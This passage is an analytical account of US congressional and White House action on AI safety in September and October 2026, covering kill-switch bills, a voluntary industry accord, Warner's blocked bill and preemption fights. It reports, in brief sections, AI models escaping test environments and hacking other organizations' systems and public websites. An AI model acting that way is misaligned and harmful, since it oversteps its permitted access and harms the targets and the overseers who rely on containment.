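Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the requirement could apply to search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that check prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

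The next day Paul told reporters that regulating a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor would be "crazy". Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) also quotes Kennedy as seeing "no appetite in my caucus" for acting on AI. Paul was right that a requirement this broad needed hearings, but his prescription example was an argument for a narrower definition. Thresholds like those in the Lieu–Moran bill would exclude most medical software, though not every product built on a large model.

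The one AI bill the House scheduled that week, the Ratepayer Protection Act, deals with who pays for the new power lines and substations that large data centers need. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, had introduced it in June. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 52 to 0, and House leaders planned a vote between 15 and 17 September under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

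The bill would apply to new electricity agreements for data centers that draw at least 100 megawatts. State regulators would have to consider making those customers pay the full cost of the equipment built for them, even if a project were later canceled. They would have two years to decide and could say no. States that had already considered a similar rule would not have to do so again, and Saunders suspected that this would exempt many of the places with the most data centers.

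A federal deadline could still make a difference where regulators had not considered the question. The bill got unanimous support in committee partly because it required so little. It also left the final decision to the states, which avoided the main dispute over preemption. On 28 September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only action on AI that Congress could plausibly take before the election.

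### Why the safety bills did not move

Members often blamed the calendar. Congress was still away on 10 September, and the House planned to leave again about a week later. The Senate stayed until the end of the month but had other work. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished business that included a federal budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

That was a good reason not to expect the Senate draft to become law in September, since its sponsors had not published a text, but it does not explain why the older bills did not move. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had been in the Senate Commerce Committee for almost a year, and the FRONTIER Act and the Lieu–Moran bill had been before the House since July. House leaders also set their own calendar, and they found time for the electricity bill.

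The committees were a more lasting obstacle. Cruz had scheduled a markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, before the August recess, but canceled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In September he spoke of scheduling another but did not know whether he could get agreement from both parties. In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee had approved the electricity bill with no votes against but had taken no recorded action on the FRONTIER Act.

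Supporters of regulation had not united behind one bill. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill relied on the Energy Department, the Lieu–Moran bill on Homeland Security, the FRONTIER Act on Commerce, and the Sanders–Casar bill on a proposed new department. The choice of department affected which officials would see companies' secrets and which committees would oversee those officials, so it was hard to settle quickly. But Republican leaders could have chosen one bill and pushed the committees to work on it. Their reluctance to do so was partly why the committees were divided.

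Trump's opposition strengthened that reluctance. He could veto a bill, and Republican leaders had little to gain, weeks before an election, by passing one against a danger their own president had called a hoax. This explains Johnson's position better than Thune's, since Thune was still working on his bill the day after Trump's post. House Republicans had been slow to act even on the framework Trump sent them in March, so his opposition was not the only reason Congress did not act.

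Preemption probably mattered less in September than it had in 2025. It still divided Cruz and Cantwell, and the FRONTIER Act lost support among Democrats and safety groups because of it. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, had predicted in March that it would be one of the hardest issues to settle. But the Hawley–Blumenthal and Lieu–Moran bills, which would have left state safety laws alone, did not advance either. Paul objected to Kennedy's bill because he did not want to regulate a whole industry without hearings. The reported disputes in the Senate talks were about testing, disclosure and the Commerce Department's powers. Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI, although her bill included preemption.

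Republican leaders' unwillingness to take up a safety bill, reinforced by Trump, explains more of Congress's inaction in September than the dispute over state laws does. If those leaders did want to pass a bill, preemption could still decide its fate, because they would need Democratic votes in the Senate.

Democrats also had a reason to wait, because they expected to control at least one chamber in January. According to Solender, Lieu had privately suggested that they create a bipartisan committee on AI if they won the House. Jeffries could demand immediate action without uniting his party behind a bill, because Johnson decided what the House voted on. On 15 September, Johnson said that he and Trump "are summoning" the leaders of the AI companies to a meeting at the White House, possibly within a week.

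## 29 September 2026: the accord is signed and the Senate blocks a binding bill

The meeting Johnson had announced took place at the White House two weeks later, on Tuesday, 29 September. Six technology executives promised to control and audit their most capable AI models, and Trump signed the accord with them. Earlier that day in the Senate, Ted Cruz had blocked a bill that would have let the government set enforceable safety standards for AI developers.

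### The lunch and the signing

Trump spent part of the morning launching America.gov, an AI-powered website for federal services, and promised not to "stifle" the technology (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). He then had lunch with Johnson, several Cabinet members and more than a dozen technology executives. Roll Call reported that the guests included Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jeff Bezos of Amazon.

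Afterwards House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke to reporters in the driveway with executives behind him. He called the gathering one of the most historic ever held in the building, said he had urged it for weeks, and announced that "we have just formally signed a new document". His office published the speech as *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026).

Despite the "we", Johnson does not appear among the signers, and his signature could not have bound the House anyway. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists the signers as Trump, Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Brockman is OpenAI's president, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the main speech at the company's developer conference that day.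 Amazon, which also develops AI models, did not sign, although Bezos was at the lunch.

Trump and Johnson took reporters' questions about the accord before its text was public. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reports that Johnson referred to "consequences" for companies that fell short. Trump said that "there should be tremendous self-regulation". When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Later that day he posted the accord on Truth Social, his social media platform. It had one page of text and one page of signatures, and it named no consequences. Trump also signed an executive order that day replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the accord's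 title uses the new term.

Johnson pledged that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel" and "further deliberate in the days ahead", but he did not promise a bill or say what he would want in one. The House was in recess and could not have voted on a bill until after the election.

He also explained why Congress had not passed a law. He said consensus had been "elusive" since the House task force and the Senate working group of 2024. He added that the technology had moved so fast that much of the groups' work was now obsolete, and that the industry had also found it hard to agree.

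This account leaves out some of Johnson's part in the delay. House leaders let the task force expire in January 2025, when they could have asked it to keep up with the technology. The FRONTIER Act had been in committee since July with sponsors from both parties, and Johnson had called himself "very optimistic" about the draft in June. Rapid change is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but Congress can leave those to an agency, as the FRONTIER Act would. Disagreement within the industry is a weaker reason, because Congress often regulates companies that disagree, and OpenAI had asked that month for a law, even an imperfect one.

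### What the companies promised

The accord's opening principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company should also earn the trust of its customers and the public. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four "layers of controls and audits" and processes for fixing problems promptly.

The first layer is internal controls. A company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or otherwise gain unintended access to technical systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this part to recent incidents at three of the signers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models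 reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar failures.

An internal team then checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The accord calls for this team to have real authority but lets each company's executives decide how much. The team might need that authority. According to Basu, The New York Times reported that day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

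The remaining layers are an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board. The committee receives reports from the internal teams and outside auditors and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

As written, some of the accord's commitments go further than state law. California's SB 53 requires neither an outside audit nor a board committee. Illinois requires an outside audit, but no law in force requires all six signers to have one. If the companies keep their commitments, a developer that has never let outsiders check its safety work will have to start doing so.

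However, the auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what those controls are meant to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as designed. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have required auditors to judge whether a developer's safety framework was good enough, as well as whether the developer followed it.

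The board committee will probably also matter more at some companies than at others. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace a director who resists him. Nvidia mostly sells chips to the other signers, and it is unclear how much of the accord applies to it because the text does not define a frontier model.

The accord omits some duties that already exist in California. It does not require companies to publish a safety plan, release audit results or report incidents to any government. It also contains no promise to slow down, although Amodei, Altman and Musk had all supported a slower pace earlier in September. A company that signs can keep training a model that fails an audit, and can release it, as long as the company is working on the problem.

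The accord sets no penalty or deadline and names nobody to enforce it. A company that still had no auditor after a year could say it was looking for one. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improve, but set no schedule. Antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree to at such meetings. Companies can usually share safety practices, but an agreement to delay products would be much riskier legally, and only Congress could give them a secure exemption.

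None of the promises concerns state law, although the White House and Republican leaders had spent a year and a half trying to override state AI laws. A voluntary agreement cannot preempt a statute in any case. The signers must still obey SB 53 in full and, from January, New York's RAISE Act.

The accord addresses federal law in one cautious sentence: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The companies add that they will carry out the steps whether or not a law requires them to.

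### What "morally binding" means in law

No court could enforce the accord directly, as it could a constitution, although Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It isn't a statute, because Congress did not pass it, or a regulation, because no agency issued it under a power from Congress. Although Trump signed it, it isn't an executive order either, because it gives no instructions to federal officials. It is probably not a contract, because a contract normally requires each side to give something in return, and the government promised the companies nothing.

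The signatures could still matter indirectly in court. The FTC has often sued companies for deception when they broke public promises about privacy, and a signer that advertised outside audits but never had any done could face a similar case. The FTC may be reluctant to sue companies the president has vouched for, but state attorneys general enforce similar laws. SB 53, which the White House's March framework would probably have displaced, also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

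These laws would not cover a company that was merely slow or careless. A promise with no deadline is hard to break, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the company had misled people, not just that its controls were poor.

A Newsweek commentary, summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026), attacked the whole idea of regulating by morality, arguing that AI cannot conceive of morality and that few people associate the word with corporate boardrooms. The first point is a little unfair to the accord, which asks for moral conduct from executives, not from their models. The bigger problem is that moral pressure works when other people can see who has broken a promise, and the accord sends audit reports to a committee of the company's own directors. Outsiders would mostly learn of a breach from a leak or an accident.

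The accord had a precedent in July 2023, when seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at President Biden's White House. One was to test the security of their models internally and externally before release. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered the same issues. More than three years later, Congress had passed no such law, and four of the seven companies made another voluntary commitment at the White House, again about outside scrutiny.

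### Mark Warner's bill

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had a binding alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill was so new that it did not yet have a number. Warner had planned to ask the Senate on 24 September to pass it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*), but made the request on the day of the White House lunch.

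Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set mandatory technical standards and security controls for developers. Frontier developers would also have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before releasing it. Trump's order of 2 June had only invited companies to submit models for a 30-day review.

| | The accord | Warner's bill | California's SB 53 |
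|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Blocked in the Senate | In force since January 2026 |
| Who sets the safety standards | Each company, helped by regular meetings among the signers | A board in the Commerce Department | Each company, in a framework that large developers must publish and follow |
| Outside scrutiny | An independent auditor or evaluator | Government access at least 45 days before release | No audit required |
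| Reporting incidents to government | None | 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger of death or serious injury |

Under California's SB 53, each developer chooses its own safety standards. The main advance in Warner's bill was to take that choice away from the companies, and its board could have told a developer that its precautions were inadequate. But the bill's reporting deadlines were looser than California's.

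Warner told the Senate that the bill was "as pared down as possible" and that he had not met a member of either party who saw no need to act. He wanted to address safety first because a failure there could deny Congress the chance to address jobs, legal liability or national security. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a Democratic co-sponsor, asked whether AI companies heading for very large stock market flotations would "voluntarily regulate themselves as opposed to maximize the value of that IPO".

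Events that week partly supported his argument. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion but warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report cited by Basu. Altman's behavior fit the argument less well. He said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that a company can put safety ahead of the stock market, at least for a while. But OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay did not remove the pressure to grow.

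Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, also spoke for the bill. He mentioned the incidents that AI companies had disclosed in recent weeks and credited some of those companies for the steps they had taken in response. He presented the bill as only one part of a "comprehensive approach" to keeping AI under control.

### Why Cruz objected

Warner had asked for unanimous consent, so Cruz's objection was enough to stop the bill. Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety and was still working on the catastrophic-risk bill with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. He gave several reasons for rejecting Warner's version.

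He thought it gave the safety board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and preferred a role for "independent judges". The Fable 5 ban in June makes this a serious concern, but senators could fix it without giving up the standards or the early access. They could require the board to prove its case to a judge before it blocked a model, or guarantee a fast appeal.

Cruz also objected that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". Rand Paul had made a similar complaint about John Kennedy's kill switch bill two weeks earlier. It applies to Warner's request too, since passing his bill by unanimous consent would have created a new regulator without a hearing or a recorded vote. But Cruz had negotiated his own bill in private with Thune and Klobuchar, and they had published no text. Cruz also chairs the Commerce Committee, the most natural place for a hearing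 or markup of Warner's bill.

He also could not offer the Senate anything else that day. A few hours earlier, Everett and Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that both Cruz and Klobuchar considered their talks to be at a standstill. The committee would not act before the election, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill by then. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said. He expected any markup to come in the lame-duck session.

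Cruz's remaining demand was about preemption. He said federal standards on advanced AI "must also address" the patchwork of state laws, and he described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China. Roll Call did not report any preemption clause in Warner's bill, and Cruz's complaint suggests that it had none. If so, the bill would have set a federal floor, and developers would have had to satisfy the new board as well as California, New York and Illinois.

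That would make matters worse in the view of someone who believes overlapping rules slow American companies down. Cruz also had a tactical reason to object. Many Democrats want binding safety rules, and many Republicans want to override state laws. If the Senate passed safety rules alone, Republicans would lose much of what they could offer in exchange for preemption. Democrats had held out against preemption in the spring because passing it alone would have weakened their position in bargaining for safety rules. Each side therefore has a reason to block a measure it could accept until it gets the one it wants.

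It is uncertain how much Cruz's demand on state laws contributed to the objection. He had enough other complaints to object without it, and the reported disputes in his own talks were about other things. But given the demand, adding judges and holding hearings would probably not have won him over unless Warner also accepted some preemption.

Even without an objection, the bill would not have become law in September. The House was away, and Trump could have vetoed it. Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing the bill and expected Congress to be out until after the 3 November election. Schatz told reporters that senators should return early if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before then, and otherwise take up the subject in the lame-duck session.

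### Two Republicans with other plans

Josh Hawley did not think voluntary promises were enough. In an article in The Washington Post that day, he argued that national security required government testing of AI models before release. He was already pressing for a vote on his testing bill with Richard Blumenthal, and now planned another bill on AI companies' legal liability. A liability law could strengthen the accord's opening principle, that companies are "responsible" for safety, by giving injured people a new right to compensation, which the accord does not.

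Thom Tillis's position was closer to the White House's. He doubted that one meeting could solve the problem of AI regulation and saw it as "getting the process started". He wanted the industry to work out which rules it could operate under and perhaps develop a certification like the one for international quality management standards, where outside bodies check compliance.

Tillis also expected state legislatures to take guidance from what Washington was doing. Although he cast the only vote for the moratorium in 2025, he said the states had a part in the process. His remark was too vague to show that he had changed his position on preemption, since states could follow Washington's lead voluntarily or because a federal law required it.

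### Was Congress in the back seat?

Roll Call headlined its account of the day "Congress continues back-seat role", which accurately describes who acted. The president called the executives together and signed the accord, and Congress had no formal part in it. The Senate did not vote on Warner's bill or debate it at length. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). By 4 October, Trump had also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

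The phrase is less accurate about why Congress was there, because it suggests that the White House had pushed lawmakers aside. Johnson said he had urged the meeting for weeks, and he used it to defend self-regulation. Cruz's objection was also deliberate. Republican leaders in Congress had the power to act and largely chose to leave AI safety to the president and the companies.

Rank-and-file members had less choice because they could write bills and make speeches but did not control the legislative calendar. Among them, Warner, Schatz, Kim, Hawley and Blumenthal all wanted binding rules, and the House sponsors of the FRONTIER Act came from both parties. California did not wait for Washington. It served its subpoena on OpenAI on the day of the signing and enacted more AI laws the next day.

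### A substitute for law, or a first step

Basu describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. Trump's comments fit that description, since he praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and did not ask Congress for safety legislation. David Sacks, his AI adviser, treated the accord as a success in itself and credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

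Johnson instead called the day "a very, very important first step in what we're all trying to achieve together". The accord's sentence about codifying the steps also suggests that more could follow, and Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters that it was only "a start". But Johnson described it as a step toward consensus among technology leaders, and he never said that the next one would be a law. The codification sentence, with its "may" and "over time", commits nobody to supporting a bill. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to turn the agreement into law, which reads more into that sentence than it contains.

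The timing weakens the claim that the accord directly replaced legislation. The Senate talks had stalled before the executives sat down to lunch, and the House had gone home, so no bill was on its way to passage. If the accord did replace a law, it did so by making the lack of one easier to defend. Johnson could point to "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review" when reporters asked what Washington was doing, a question he would have found much harder to answer a week earlier.

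In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, argued that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord's text supports him. Each signer chooses its controls, its auditor and the members of its board committee. It also decides how much the auditor sees, and no outside authority can tell it that the result is too weak.

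Sacks's defense still deserves a fair hearing. Developers understand their models better than any agency does, and detailed government controls might target the wrong dangers or take years to revise. Companies that had been feuding over safety, including hostile rivals OpenAI and Musk's xAI, also agreed to the accord quickly. Many safety advocates want outside audits and board oversight, and the companies can start on both without waiting for Congress.

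These are good reasons to welcome the accord, but they don't make a law unnecessary. Sacks's "accepting responsibility" would mean more if a company lost something by failing. Legislators could keep the flexibility he values by letting developers choose their controls, while adding a deadline, published audit results and a penalty for ignoring them. Such a law would be modest, and the FRONTIER Act already contains much of it.

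Codifying the accord could also either strengthen or relax the rules for its six signers, depending on the bill's preemption clause. As a federal floor, the accord's four layers would add outside audits and board oversight to the duties that California and New York already impose. As a federal ceiling, they could leave the public with less protection than it has now, because the accord contains no duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident to the government.

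## October 2026: warnings of a new push for a moratorium on state AI laws

By early October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the lame-duck session after the November election to pass an AI bill of their choosing. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported this in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, published in the newsletter Transformer on 9 October. Democrats then looked increasingly likely to win both chambers, which gave Republicans an obvious reason to act before the new Congress began in January. Republican leaders had been trying to override state AI laws since the spring of 2025.

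### The bills that worried Democrats

Hashim and Irwin named two bills that Republicans might choose, the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Both have a Democratic co-author and are quite different from the sweeping moratorium of 2025. Each would impose federal duties on developers while overriding some state laws.

The Senate draft was a long way from a deal. The FRONTIER Act at least had a full text, and that week it gained partial support from Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee. His support mattered more than most members' because the bill had been pending in his committee since July. The same committee had written the ten-year ban in 2025. After the Senate struck the ban, Guthrie said he would look for another way to get federal preemption, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. The FRONTIER Act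 could give him one, although it would override far fewer laws than the ban would have.

Guthrie also said he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue". This was a real change from the 2025 ban, which contained no safety requirements. But supporters of a kill switch can still disagree about who should control it, and the Kennedy and Lieu–Moran bills differed on this point. Congress could also create a federal kill switch without overriding state safety laws.

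Many Democrats considered the FRONTIER Act unacceptable because of its preemption clause. Party leaders also resented Lori Trahan for bypassing them to propose it. Two House Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, also disliked the preemption clause and previewed their own bill, which would create a federal agency to set standards and give the government an "emergency switch" to shut down models.

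Maria Cantwell, who would chair the Senate Commerce Committee if Democrats won the Senate, published a framework that week. It called for the government and independent experts to exercise "constant oversight" of frontier models, and did not discuss preemption. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who had long argued for a pause on state AI laws, replied that there would be "no compromise" unless she got serious about preempting state regulation of frontier models.

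Thierer's demand was much narrower than the 2025 ban, covering the kind of law that the FRONTIER Act targets and that only California, New York and Illinois had enacted. Cantwell had not ruled out all preemption, so the two positions could be reconciled. The order was probably the harder problem, since Cantwell wanted strong federal rules before discussing state laws and Thierer wanted a commitment on state laws first.

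Hashim and Irwin thought Democrats were publishing so many proposals partly to keep the two bills they feared from gaining momentum. They expected none of the bills to pass in 2026 and noted that even a Democratic Congress would need some Republican votes.

### Why another attempt was plausible

On the day of the Senate's 99–1 vote, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, warned in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025) that supporters of the moratorium might try again. He thought the first attempt was probably a "reconnaissance-in-force", an attack meant partly to test the other side's defenses, because most people had not expected such an aggressive measure to survive the Byrd Rule.

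The warning was sound, since the second attempt came that November. His explanation that the first attempt was a probe is less convincing, because Ted Cruz spent weeks rewriting the ban to satisfy the parliamentarian and then bargained with Marsha Blackburn to save it. Mowshowitz himself thought the ban had looked for a while as if it might pass.

By March 2026 he was slightly more hopeful. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, his response to the White House's proposal to Congress, he welcomed its recognition that supporters could not just attach a moratorium on all state AI laws to "a few child safety rules". He also agreed that the federal government should make its own policy if it wants to stop others from making it. But his subtitle, "An Improvement, But My Offer Is (Still Almost) Nothing", made clear that he would concede very little in return.

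Hashim and Irwin named no Republican who had announced a lame-duck push, but this was only mildly reassuring because the 2025 campaign to use the defense bill had not become public until mid-November. Its supporters had also kept their text private. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) inferred from the last-minute use of a must-pass bill that the provision might resemble the ban the Senate had just rejected.

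The best public evidence for a new attempt came from Cruz, who expected any markup of his catastrophic-risk bill in the lame-duck session and wanted federal standards to deal with state laws. But his talks with Klobuchar had stalled.

A narrower bill might also face weaker opposition than the 2025 moratorium did. Children's advocates, musicians, Republican governors and AI safety groups all fought the moratorium. Leicht observed in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that nobody who cared about any of AI's harms wanted broad preemption with nothing in return, which made it easy for these groups to stay together. Mowshowitz complained in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that neither side had raised the long-term governance of AI, and that opponents had talked about side effects on copyright.

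The FRONTIER Act would not preempt state laws on children and artists' voices. Parents and musicians would therefore have much less reason to fight it, and safety groups might have to defend the state frontier AI laws without them. Transformer had warned after the 2025 vote that safety groups could win when their interests matched those of more powerful allies, but that those interests often would not match. A modest bill with federal duties was therefore probably a greater danger to California's SB 53 than another sweeping moratorium.

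### What the accord gave each side

The accord gave supporters of preemption a new answer to the complaint that they would leave AI unregulated. They could argue that states have less reason to write their own rules if the leading developers are auditing themselves. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes other signs of restraint. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, and on 28 September it decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, then its latest model, because of safety concerns.

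But a company can end a voluntary pause at any time. Opponents of preemption could also cite the accord as proof that Washington still had no binding rule, even after the president had brought the leading companies together. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, covered the accord alongside the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow down AI. Such an agreement would go far beyond any state law.

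News from OpenAI made it harder to claim that AI companies were handling safety adequately. Hashim and Irwin reported that OpenAI had fired three employees, one of whom believed the reason was "prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests. David Robinson, a member of its safety team, resigned and wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it rushed from one launch to the next. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Every regulator makes this kind of trade-off, but Altman's remark is also a reason to let someone other than the company decide how much harm is acceptable.

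The recent hacks also affected the argument over which state laws Congress should override. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) pointed out that the models that attacked Hugging Face and government websites had not been released to the public. Because the failures happened during research and testing, MacCarthy and Beier wanted legal rules for the development process. They cited a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments had gone wrong.

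In March the White House had asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development. There is a good case for Congress to write a single national rule on development, because a failure in one company's laboratory can hurt people anywhere. But if Congress had only barred state regulation, no AI safety statute would have covered development, the stage at which the summer's attacks began.

The White House's main new step was the Super Intelligence Force, which it unveiled in early October. The Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was to report on AI's risks. Trump had promised an "AI Force" and an AI czar on 19 September, in a post pledging that his administration would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth.

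Putting an intelligence chief in charge suited the White House's argument that AI development is a national security matter and therefore not one for the states. The Force also gave Republicans something to cite besides the accord. But it could not override a state law, and creating it gave the administration no new power to make developers test their models.

### What the states did, and what a moratorium would have stopped

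California enacted far more AI and technology rules in September than Congress did. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two laws on independent evaluators and AI auditors on 9 September. He also approved 13 bills on children's safety online, seven on data centers' use of energy and water, and another 13 AI bills on 30 September, according to Lau and colleagues.

One of the child safety bills, SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, requires operators of companion chatbots to have crisis protocols, parental controls and outside child safety audits. Another, AB 1709, bars platforms from giving users under 16 autoplay, personalized feeds and other features the law treats as addictive. The No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, prohibits employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or fire workers.

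Newsom, whose state regulates AI more actively than any other, also vetoed several bills that labor unions supported, including one that would have restricted replacing mental health workers with AI.

Florida's attorney general, who had sued OpenAI in June, sought in September to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Florida has a Republican government, so the pressure on AI companies was not coming only from Democratic states.

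Some proposals for a new federal law would have stopped more of this than others. The table compares the likely effects of three, though courts could read some of the clauses differently.

| State action | House moratorium (May 2025) | White House framework (March 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Blocked | Probably blocked | Mostly displaced, with federal duties in their place |
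| Adam's Law on companion chatbots | Blocked | Possibly blocked | Left in force |
| AB 1709 on addictive features | Possibly blocked for personalized feeds | Probably left in force | Left in force |
| No Robo Bosses Act | Blocked | Blocked only if a court finds the burden undue | Left in force |
| Laws on data centers' energy and water use | Left in force | Probably left in force | Left in force |
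| Lawsuits over misleading safety claims | Unclear, because the exemption for general laws was badly drafted | Mostly unaffected | Mostly unaffected |

Florida's request is the hardest case. Most proposals would let states keep their general consumer protection laws, so a suit over false safety claims could go ahead. But Florida also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models until it had independent guardrails. OpenAI could argue that such an order would regulate AI development as a statute would. If the FRONTIER Act passed, OpenAI could also argue that Florida was trying to impose an outside audit, one of the three areas the bill would bar states from regulating. A judge might then award Florida money or order OpenAI to correct its claims, but refuse to halt development, the remedy that would change OpenAI's work the most.

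SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. The House moratorium would have made that protection unenforceable. The FRONTIER Act would probably leave it in place, because whistleblowing is not among the three areas. That would help employees, since the bill contains no whistleblower protection of its own.

Supporters of preemption had their best case on the frontier AI laws, since the three statutes put similar duties on the same few companies, and a third version of the same report adds little safety. But Congress could remove some of the duplication without overriding the state laws. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that Illinois, like California and New York, lets developers meet certain duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Congress would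 only have to create that standard, which would satisfy companies that mainly object to repeated paperwork, but not those that want relief from stricter state rules.

### The votes for a lame-duck bill

The lame-duck session would give Republicans more reason to act, but they would still need at least seven senators from outside the party to end debate on an ordinary bill in the Senate. Republicans would want a deal more as a Democratic victory looked more likely, while Democrats who expected to run the Senate in January had little reason to supply those votes.

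Unanimous consent was even less promising. It is hard to imagine Ed Markey, who had fought preemption in the 2025 defense bill, staying silent.

Budget reconciliation was the only route that needed no Democrats. But Congress would first have to adopt a budget resolution that allowed such a bill, and supporters would again have to tie the ban to federal money. They would have only a few weeks and would need nearly every Republican senator, after a year in which Republican governors and legislators had kept objecting to federal interference. Republicans in the states still disagreed about preemption in December. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah AI bill the White House had opposed, spoke at a panel debate on preemption on 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

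That left the annual defense bill or a year-end spending bill. Both would need Democratic votes in the Senate, but a senator who disliked preemption would have to weigh that against holding up military pay or risking a government shutdown. The defense bill's negotiators had refused to fight over preemption in 2025. A preemption clause limited to catastrophic risk would draw fewer opponents, and it would be easier to defend if it came with the FRONTIER Act's federal duties.

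Republicans would need Democratic help to pass a bill by this route, so they could not "ram through" one on their own as Democrats feared. The greater risk for defenders of state laws was that enough Democrats would accept the exchange. Klobuchar was negotiating in the Senate, and three House Democrats had sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's name on the bill made it easier for Republicans to call preemption bipartisan, which helps explain why Democratic leaders were so annoyed with her.

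Passing the FRONTIER Act in December would have been less secretive than the 2025 attempt, because its text had been public since July. Opponents could still object that no committee had voted on it, and that defeated or retiring members would help override state laws without facing voters again. If leaders put it in the defense bill, members would also have no separate vote on preemption.

A serious attack by an AI system could have changed these calculations. On 29 October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that there had been no major damage because security researchers had carried out most of the important recent hacks, but that "we are playing on borrowed time". A disaster would have made it harder for Democrats to hold out for a better bill in January and for Republicans to insist that companies could regulate themselves. Congress might then have passed whichever safety bill was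 closest to ready, including its preemption clause.

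## November and December 2026: an election changes the bargaining over preemption

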